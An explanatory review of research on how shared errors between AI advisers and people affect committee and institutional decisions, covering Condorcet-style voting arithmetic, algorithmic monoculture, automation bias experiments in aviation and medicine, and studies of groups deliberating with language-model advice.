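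With 1.64 votes, the software can reverse a majority of five to four but not one of six to three. The committee is therefore right whenever at least six members are right, which happens 72.97 percent of the time. Exactly five members are right in 17.15 percent of cases and exactly four in 7.35 percent. In these cases, 24.50 percent in all, the software decides the vote, and it is right 80 percent of the time. The committee's overall probability of being right is 0.7297 + 0.8 × 0.2450 = 0.926.

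An office could apply this rule without logarithms by following the members when at least six of them agree and the software otherwise. It would not need a precise estimate of the software's accuracy, because any weight between one and three votes gives the same decisions. The same people and software are right 80, 83 or 92.6 percent of the time, depending on how the committee uses the advice.

### When the example does not apply

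Real members may share errors even without software. Suppose one file in five is misleading, and each member is right 30 percent of the time on those files and 80 percent on the rest. Each member is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80.4 percent of the time, so this committee would lose almost no accuracy by copying the software. An office therefore cannot tell whether shared advice is harmful until it knows how its staff performed as a group without the advice.

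Language models learn from human writing, so the software may plausibly also share the members' errors, in which case 1.64 votes is too high. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models with human forecasters and found that, before ChatGPT appeared, people had overestimated and underestimated much the same subjects as the models. This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only five subject categories.

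Copying the adviser is a good policy if it is far more accurate than the group. Software that is right 95 percent of the time beats the independent majority by five points. The weighted rule still does better, at 96.9 percent, because when eight or nine people agree against the software, they are usually right. The members' votes stop affecting the result only when the software is right about 99.95 percent of the time, since it then outweighs all nine of them.

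Wrongly refusing a hardship payment can also do more harm than wrongly granting one, so a committee might require more than a bare majority to refuse. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to choose such thresholds, based on the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The method allows for models sharing errors to different degrees on good and bad cases, which the nine-member example leaves out.

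Finally, a public body owes a claimant reasons for its decision, and a vote count does not provide them. A city that used the weighted rule could truthfully tell a claimant that four members and a program had outvoted five other members, but this would not explain why she had lost.

Condorcet's model also assumes that voters never talk to each other. Deliberation usually makes each voter more accurate because people share what they know, though it also makes their opinions more alike, which looks harmful in the arithmetic. Copying a verdict makes votes more alike without giving anyone new evidence. We need experiments to learn how much real groups copy and whether they talk less when they have advice.

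### Many institutions with one supplier

The same problem can arise between institutions that never meet, if they buy their advice from one company. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

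Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both used human evaluators. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the favourite in either ranking is on average better than its runner-up. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must take the algorithm's runner-up, whereas its own evaluator's favourite would often still have been available. The second condition is that a firm hiring second has better candidates left to choose from when its rival has chosen less accurately. A firm that adopts the algorithm therefore leaves a worse pool for its rival, but has no reason to take that into account.

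The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make every driver's journey slower. It does not depend on a crisis or sudden economic change, which makes the loss hard to notice. The loss can also be small. In one example with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4 percent less than if both firms had used people. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 from the algorithm and 0.552 from human evaluators.

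Kleinberg and Raghavan also found cases where their conditions fail. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Under another, a firm choosing among fifteen candidates can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using a separate, equally accurate one. An algorithm that is accurate enough is better for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

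The theorem applies less well to public benefits, because cities do not compete for claimants. If every city adopted a more accurate score, the average decision would improve, but the distribution of errors would change. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five refuse one creditworthy applicant in 100,000, but if they share one score, they all refuse the same one in ten. In finance, shared models can also make many firms fail together.

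### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Consulting several language models from different companies may not protect an institution from these problems, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models in one collection, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in the other, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies, so better models may be worse at checking each other.

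Random guessing is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one with 38 models and ten benchmarks. They subtracted the agreement expected from each pair's error rates and from how often the other models chose particular wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns, as measured with a file-compression program, and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. How similar their answers were in meaning made almost no difference, so a city could not find independent advisers by choosing models whose answers seem to differ in meaning. The correction also leaves out shared errors on tempting wrong answers, which still mislead a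 committee even if every model is prone to them.

Forecasts and estimates allow a more direct measure, the correlation between two models' errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

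*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation is between 0.64 and 0.67 when calculated with methods that give extreme values less influence. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the study found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than others.

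*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies the group most similar to the committee in the worked example. Nine models from seven families judged the same items, and together they were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Their majority was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than it would have been if their errors were independent. No weighting of the votes could fix this, because weights cannot add information that the votes lack.

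Shared errors are also harder to notice because they reduce disagreement among advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. With independent errors, at least two advisers would dissent from the rest in about 95 percent of cases. When the simulated variable that determined whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.5 between advisers, this fell to 63 percent. A committee that opens a file when its advisers disagree would therefore open fewer files, and it would receive unanimous wrong advice more often.

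Language models agree more about some qualities of a text than others. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that seven models gave to the same texts. The average correlation was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for how specific the text was. These are correlations between scores rather than errors, so they do not show which models, if any, were right. If an office scores applicants on something as vague as integrity, an applicant's score could depend more on which supplier the office chose than on anything in the file.

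Kim and colleagues also simulated what correlated models would do to a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

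The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found a job were then more likely to get one they wanted if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each company. Those latest models shared more errors than a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

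## Experiments on individuals who receive automated advice

The nine-member committee in the worked example lost accuracy because its members copied the software half the time, but that rate was an assumption. Experimenters can measure how much real people copy by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

### Measuring the cost of bad advice

In the standard design, participants work through cases whose answers the experimenter knows. The software gives the right answer on some cases, a planted wrong answer on others and no advice on the rest. Let R be participants' accuracy with right advice, W their accuracy with wrong advice and N their accuracy with none. Right advice raises accuracy by R − N, and wrong advice lowers it by N − W. Many experiments leave out the unaided cases and report only R − W, which is the sum of the gain and the loss.

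Let N be people's accuracy without advice, R their accuracy with right advice, and W their accuracy with wrong advice. If a is the share of advice that is right, people who receive it are right with probability aR + (1 − a)W. They do better than unaided people when a is greater than (N − W)/(R − W). Suppose caseworkers decide 70 percent of claims correctly on their own, 90 percent with right advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. Advice then helps on average if it is right more than 60 percent of the time. A score that is right 95 percent of the time would raise their accuracy to 87.5 percent. But for the one claimant in twenty whose score is wrong, the chance of a correct decision would fall from 70 percent to 40 percent.

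Researchers also need to know how people perform without advice to interpret individual errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors assessed breast images, and it counts any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

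### The flight simulator

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simple simulator with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and told them which button to press.

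The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every error by checking them. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and those without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made what she calls errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

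The students did not think the aid was infallible. They guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for a task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka and colleagues say in their abstract that the students without the aid outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. A commentator in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) thought the reported difference should cause alarm about cockpit design. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on each event it got right and lowered it by about 52 points on each event it got wrong. At those rates, it would have had to fail on about one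 event in five before the students did better without it.

Skitka then tried remedies on 144 more students. She told some that they must check every instruction, taught others about automation bias, and showed half of the students the word "Verify" with each instruction. Some students also had a co-pilot. None of this significantly reduced the number of events they missed.

### Making people answer for their decisions

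If people follow an aid partly because it seems to take over responsibility, making them answer for the result might reduce their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students in the simulator that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what the students had to justify. Students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for response time or for following the target with the joystick.

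An office that asks its caseworkers to account for the number of claims they close each day is making them accountable for speed. The experiment gives no reason to expect that this kind of accountability would make them check the score more carefully.

The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. An analysis done afterwards found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Imposing accountability may have had little effect because pilots already feel answerable for a flight. The link between felt accountability and fewer errors may simply reflect how careful pilots describe themselves. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona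 State University, notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear how far the results apply to people working with automation.

### Doctors

Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects doctors from wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

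Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers, 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers and 45.5 percent for very experienced readers. These falls of 37 to 60 points are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions, so they include whatever the readers gained from those suggestions. Even so, very experienced readers who rate fewer than half the images correctly have plainly not checked the suggestions against their own judgment.

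*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without it, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This suggests that experts can resist a false alarm completely, but there were only three readers at each level, so one unusually resistant expert could account for much of the difference from Dratsch's result.

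Warnings that a system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reviews an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite such a warning. It also describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases, where a hospital most wants a second opinion.

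All these systems gave a category or marked a spot on an image. A language model also generates an explanation, which gives doctors more to check but also more that could persuade them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested the effect of a language model's advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

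Three doctors scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group they were marking. Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

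The averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a flawed recommendation. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, each flawed one lowered the average score on its case by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without advice, so part of that drop is due to the absence of good advice. The training clearly did not prevent flawed advice from affecting the doctors, but without an untrained group nobody can tell whether it helped.

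### "Cognitive surrender"

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add artificial reasoning as a System 3. They argue that people can adopt its answers as their own without evaluating them, which they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but continues to reason.

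They tested the idea with seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

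The first study had 359 participants in a laboratory. Without the assistant, participants answered 45.8 percent of the puzzles correctly. With it, they answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was not. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the right answers and 79.8 percent of the wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without the assistant.

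The figure of 79.8 percent overstates the assistant's influence. Unaided people got more than half of these puzzles wrong, and the assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own, so many who followed it would have given that answer anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, about 14 points across all puzzles. If the assistant affected people only when they opened the chat, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

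A second study gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this limit, unaided accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who had used the assistant at least twice, those under time pressure were right 71.3 percent of the time when the assistant was accurate and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the assistant, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. But if an office cuts the time for each file, the quality of its decisions will probably depend more on the quality of its software.

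In the third study, half of 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice they had asked for from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

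Bonuses and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles they solved alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first and third studies, and the last column shows the result of applying the break-even formula to those percentages.

| Participants | No advice | Right advice available | Wrong advice available | Share of advice that must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
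| First study | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36 |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31 |
| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53 |

In the first study, an assistant that was wrong about half the time still improved people's accuracy slightly on average, because it corrected more mistakes than it caused. The same assistant no longer helped the motivated group on average. Wrong advice lowered this group's accuracy by 19 points compared with working alone, and that of the group without bonuses by 12 points. The unaided figures in the third study are less certain than the others because they come from one puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave's claim that incentives and feedback reduce surrender is true only of how often people reject wrong advice, since the advice did not reduce accuracy any less.

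The experiments also recorded answers and confidence, but neither shows whether a participant stopped thinking. Someone who worked hard on a puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then saw the assistant agree would look the same as someone who copied the assistant's answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the research for managers, reports Shaw and Nave's claim that System 3 is as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, but results from seven puzzles cannot establish this. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

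### Officials and selective adherence

People might follow a confident colleague as often as they follow software, so none of these experiments shows that they follow advice because it comes from software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that examined this. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

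In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, which they define in their test as deferring more to an algorithm than to a person. Their result is compatible with the simulator and mammogram studies, where people followed software against contrary evidence, because those studies had no human adviser for comparison.

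The comparison with a human adviser matters for policy. If people defer to human experts as much as to software, replacing the software with a consultant would not make officials more critical of the advice.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Unbiased scores would not prevent selective adherence, because the bias is in which scores people choose to believe. The overall override rate could also hide it. If caseworkers dismissed one high risk score in five for most applicants but one in twenty for minority applicants, the city could still publish the overall rate as evidence that caseworkers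 exercise independent judgment.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They too followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. The childcare benefits affair had recently become a national scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and it would mean that public accountability can change how officials use advice. But the switch to civil servants could also explain the difference.

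### People who ignore good advice

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithmic aversion as well as automation bias. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to stake a bonus on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. Although the model was more accurate, people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat a human.

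Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They used a common measure, the weight of advice, defined as (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate). Someone who first guesses 60, hears 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. When people estimated how heavy a stranger was from a photograph, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. National security professionals relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

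The two findings are compatible, since Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it fail, while Logg's had no record of failures to look at. Many caseworkers differ from both groups because they use a score every day but seldom learn when it was wrong, so they have little occasion to lose confidence in it.

Doctors can also get too little from a language model. In a late 2023 trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave GPT-4 to half of 50 American doctors. The median diagnostic score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. HCPLive covered the trial under the headline *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*, which leaves out the model's higher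 score when working alone.

The Pakistani researchers made the same kind of comparison and got a much better result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors first received training, and those who then had access to a language model outscored the others by more than 25 percentage points. The training, the newer model (GPT-4o) and the control group's lower scores could each explain part of the difference from Goh's trial. The gain is valuable in Pakistan, where specialists are scarce and patient loads are heavy, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. But doctors trained by the same group lost 14 points when some of the advice was wrong.

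Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not reliably improve radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own views. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions and their own views came partly from the same image. As in the nine-member committee, agreement between a radiologist and the AI was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared.

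The largest synthesis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments and reports similar results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to beat that benchmark when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall below it when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong.

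Over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore both come from an inability to tell good advice from bad. Someone with this problem will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice, and urging them to trust the software more or less only replaces one mistake with the other. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people followed right advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. An institution should want to know how large this gap is among its own staff, and the average rate at which they agree with the software does not show it.

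### Older models and rarer errors

The language-model trials by Goh, Qazi, and Shaw and Nave all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. The change matters a great deal for how often wrong advice occurs, but less for the effect of wrong advice in trials where the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would raise average accuracy, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, and people who have seen it succeed a hundred times may stop checking for them. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong cannot show how people respond when only one piece of advice in a hundred is wrong.

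*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that generative models may increase automation bias because their fluent text sounds more certain than it should, but it reports no study that tested this directly. A direct test would need to compare how people respond to the same wrong answer when it is presented as a bare score and as a persuasive paragraph. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a trial of ways to prompt doctors to question advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

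### A participant is not an official

The participants in these experiments rarely had anything to lose. If a caseworker overrides a red score and wrongly grants a payment, her manager can ask why she ignored the system. If she follows the score and is wrong, she can say that she relied on the tool the city gave her. This difference could make real officials more deferential than the students in the simulator, but professional pride or the memory of a wrongly refused claimant could make them less so. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate how much officials defer to automated advice.

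Even the accountability experiments included only a small part of what Bovens means by accountability. The students expected to explain themselves to a researcher whom they would never meet again. No court could reverse their decisions, no newspaper would report them, and a bad explanation would not affect their careers. The experiments show that expecting questions can make people more careful for an hour, but they did not test whether an annual audit or a remote chance of a lawsuit has the same effect on someone handling their four-hundredth file.

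Short studies also remove most of the ways people discover errors at work. The doctors in Pakistan could not examine the patient again the next morning, and the Dutch participants could not visit the teacher's classroom. By contrast, the caseworker in the hardship case could phone the new employer if she had time. She could also show the file to a colleague, who might know about the takeover or might simply agree that the score looked right.

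## Experiments on groups that deliberate with automated advice

When a committee discusses a case, members can share what they know and correct each other's mistakes, but they can also persuade each other to follow bad advice. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) notes that far fewer studies cover AI working with groups than with individuals. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also say in *When in Doubt!* that the understanding of how people decide together with AI is limited.

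### Groups and individuals with the same advice

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals. They asked 326 American crowdworkers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each defendant's profile listed eight facts, such as age, race and earlier offences, and included a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial scoring program that several US states have used.

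Participants first judged nine practice cases and learned the true outcome of each. They then judged six more, earning 40 cents for each correct answer. Some worked alone, while others joined a chatroom in groups of three and had to agree on an answer before they could continue. Some people dropped out, so 43 of the 92 groups had only two members. The table compares the groups with 93 individuals.

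| Percent of final answers | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Matched COMPAS | 60 | 73 |
| Matched COMPAS when it was right | 63 | 76 |
| Matched COMPAS when it was wrong | 53 | 68 |
| Were correct | 55.3 | 57.8 |

The groups followed both right and wrong predictions more often than individuals did. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, because COMPAS was right on only 56.7 percent of the profiles, so the gains from following right predictions and the losses from following wrong ones nearly cancelled out. If the software had been right 90 percent of the time and been followed at the rates seen in the experiment, the groups would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than individuals. Defendants with wrong predictions would still have been more likely to be judged correctly by an individual than by a group.

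Majority voting alone would probably not have produced this result. If three people each follow wrong advice 53 percent of the time and vote independently, the majority follows it 54.5 percent of the time, well below the 68 percent that Chiang and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough because some wrong predictions were probably more tempting than others, which could raise or lower the voting figure somewhat.

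The chat logs offer some evidence of how the advice spread. A bot opened each discussion by stating the COMPAS prediction, and many groups used it as their starting point. Others cited it in support of a view they already held, or never mentioned it. Some groups used it to break a tie, as when one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Using software as a tiebreaker can be sensible if the software is accurate and members vote before they see its advice, as in the nine-member voting example. The chatroom groups saw the advice first and used a program barely more accurate than a coin toss as a tiebreaker. They also had to reach agreement, which may have made them want a tiebreaker more than a committee that can vote would.

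Groups did better in some respects. When they correctly overruled COMPAS, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same. Individuals were about 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap for groups was about two points. Other measures of fairness showed no significant difference. Groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently in an earlier task followed COMPAS less than like-minded groups, but they were no more accurate and no better at telling when it was wrong.

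The experiment had no groups without advice, so it cannot show whether COMPAS made discussion better or worse than it would otherwise have been.

### A language model as devil's advocate

Organisations have long tried to prevent hasty agreement by asking someone to argue the other side. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, gave this job to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They put 350 people into 120 groups of two or three and gave them the same kind of task. This time, each member made a prediction alone before seeing the software's advice, and the group decided by majority after discussion.

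The advice came from a model called RiskComp, which the researchers had deliberately trained on data that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. In the experiment, it was correct for 37.5 percent of such defendants and 62.5 percent of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, challenging either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion. When it took part throughout, the program classified each member's messages. If a message analysed the case and agreed with the position GPT-3.5 was challenging, GPT-3.5 wrote a reply questioning its reasoning.

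Only the interactive version that challenged RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by about 0.14 on a standardised scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The evidence is weak because the researchers compared four versions with the control group and the only positive result barely reached significance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The improvement was mainly on familiar kinds of defendant, possibly because GPT-3.5 had no information about what was missing from the training data. A hospital or city that buys a model most needs help with those missing cases.

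Groups with the successful version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate, but rated their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). They also rated their own performance lower than any other groups did. An office that chose a version by asking staff which they liked might therefore reject the only one that helped.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a more positive experience. It reports that AI-generated counterarguments made discussion more flexible and participants more satisfied, though it also took slightly more mental effort. The experiment involved 48 people in 12 groups whose members had unequal power. Twelve groups are too few to explain why the results differ.

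When a model supplies the dissent, nobody has to risk their standing by objecting. Chiang and colleagues also hoped a model would avoid the weakness of human devil's advocates, who argue less persuasively than people who believe what they say. But a model instructed to object is no more sincere than a person playing a role. The versions that opposed the majority had no significant effect on accuracy, and some participants ignored the model when it repeated itself.

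### Facts that only one member holds

Everyone in these chatrooms saw the same profile, so members could contribute opinions and interpretations but few new facts. To study groups whose members hold different information, psychologists use hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

Suppose three people must choose between two candidates. Candidate B has three strengths, and every member knows all of them. Candidate A has six strengths, but each member knows a different two. Each member starts with three reasons for B and two for A, so they would all vote for B. They can discover that A is better only by pooling what they know. Groups often fail to do this because they spend their time on what everybody already knows and members tend to mention facts that support their first preference. *Can You Say This for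 Me?* (2026), a study of people raising points by proxy in face-to-face groups, uses a version of this task in which members choose a university president from three candidates.

The effect of automated advice on such a group depends on what information the software has. A program given only the shared facts would recommend B, giving the members another reason to stop looking. A program given every member's private notes could list A's six strengths, but somebody would first have to ask the members for them.

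A language model can also act as a facilitator, prompting people to share what they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports a large preregistered experiment on this, in which the researchers published their plan before collecting data. Groups with a language-model facilitator shared more information, partly because the least active members contributed more. But neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

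A bot can also help a group by directly supplying missing arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments in which groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. A bot compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and introduced missing ones after two, five and eight minutes. The second experiment had 2,611 participants and included conditions in which the bot was openly labelled as AI. People mentioned a wider range of arguments when the bot took part, even when it was labelled.

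This is encouraging for a committee that tends to overlook the same considerations. But the number of arguments does not show whether anyone tested them, and a participant can add to the count by repeating the bot's point. A prepared list is also less useful for an individual claim. It might remind the hardship committee that employers sometimes change, but it would not include the letter showing that this claimant's employer had changed.

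### The Habermas Machine

The strongest evidence that a language model can help people find agreement comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), in which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who grounds political legitimacy in the exchange of reasons.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the program selects the draft with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticise the statement, and the first model revises it.

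The experiments involved 5,734 people and included a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. The successful statements incorporated criticisms from the minority rather than simply restating the majority view.

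A preference of 56 percent is a modest margin, and the human mediators were participants given the job, not trained professionals. Even a tie would matter, because a city could provide the software to thousands of groups that would never get a human mediator.

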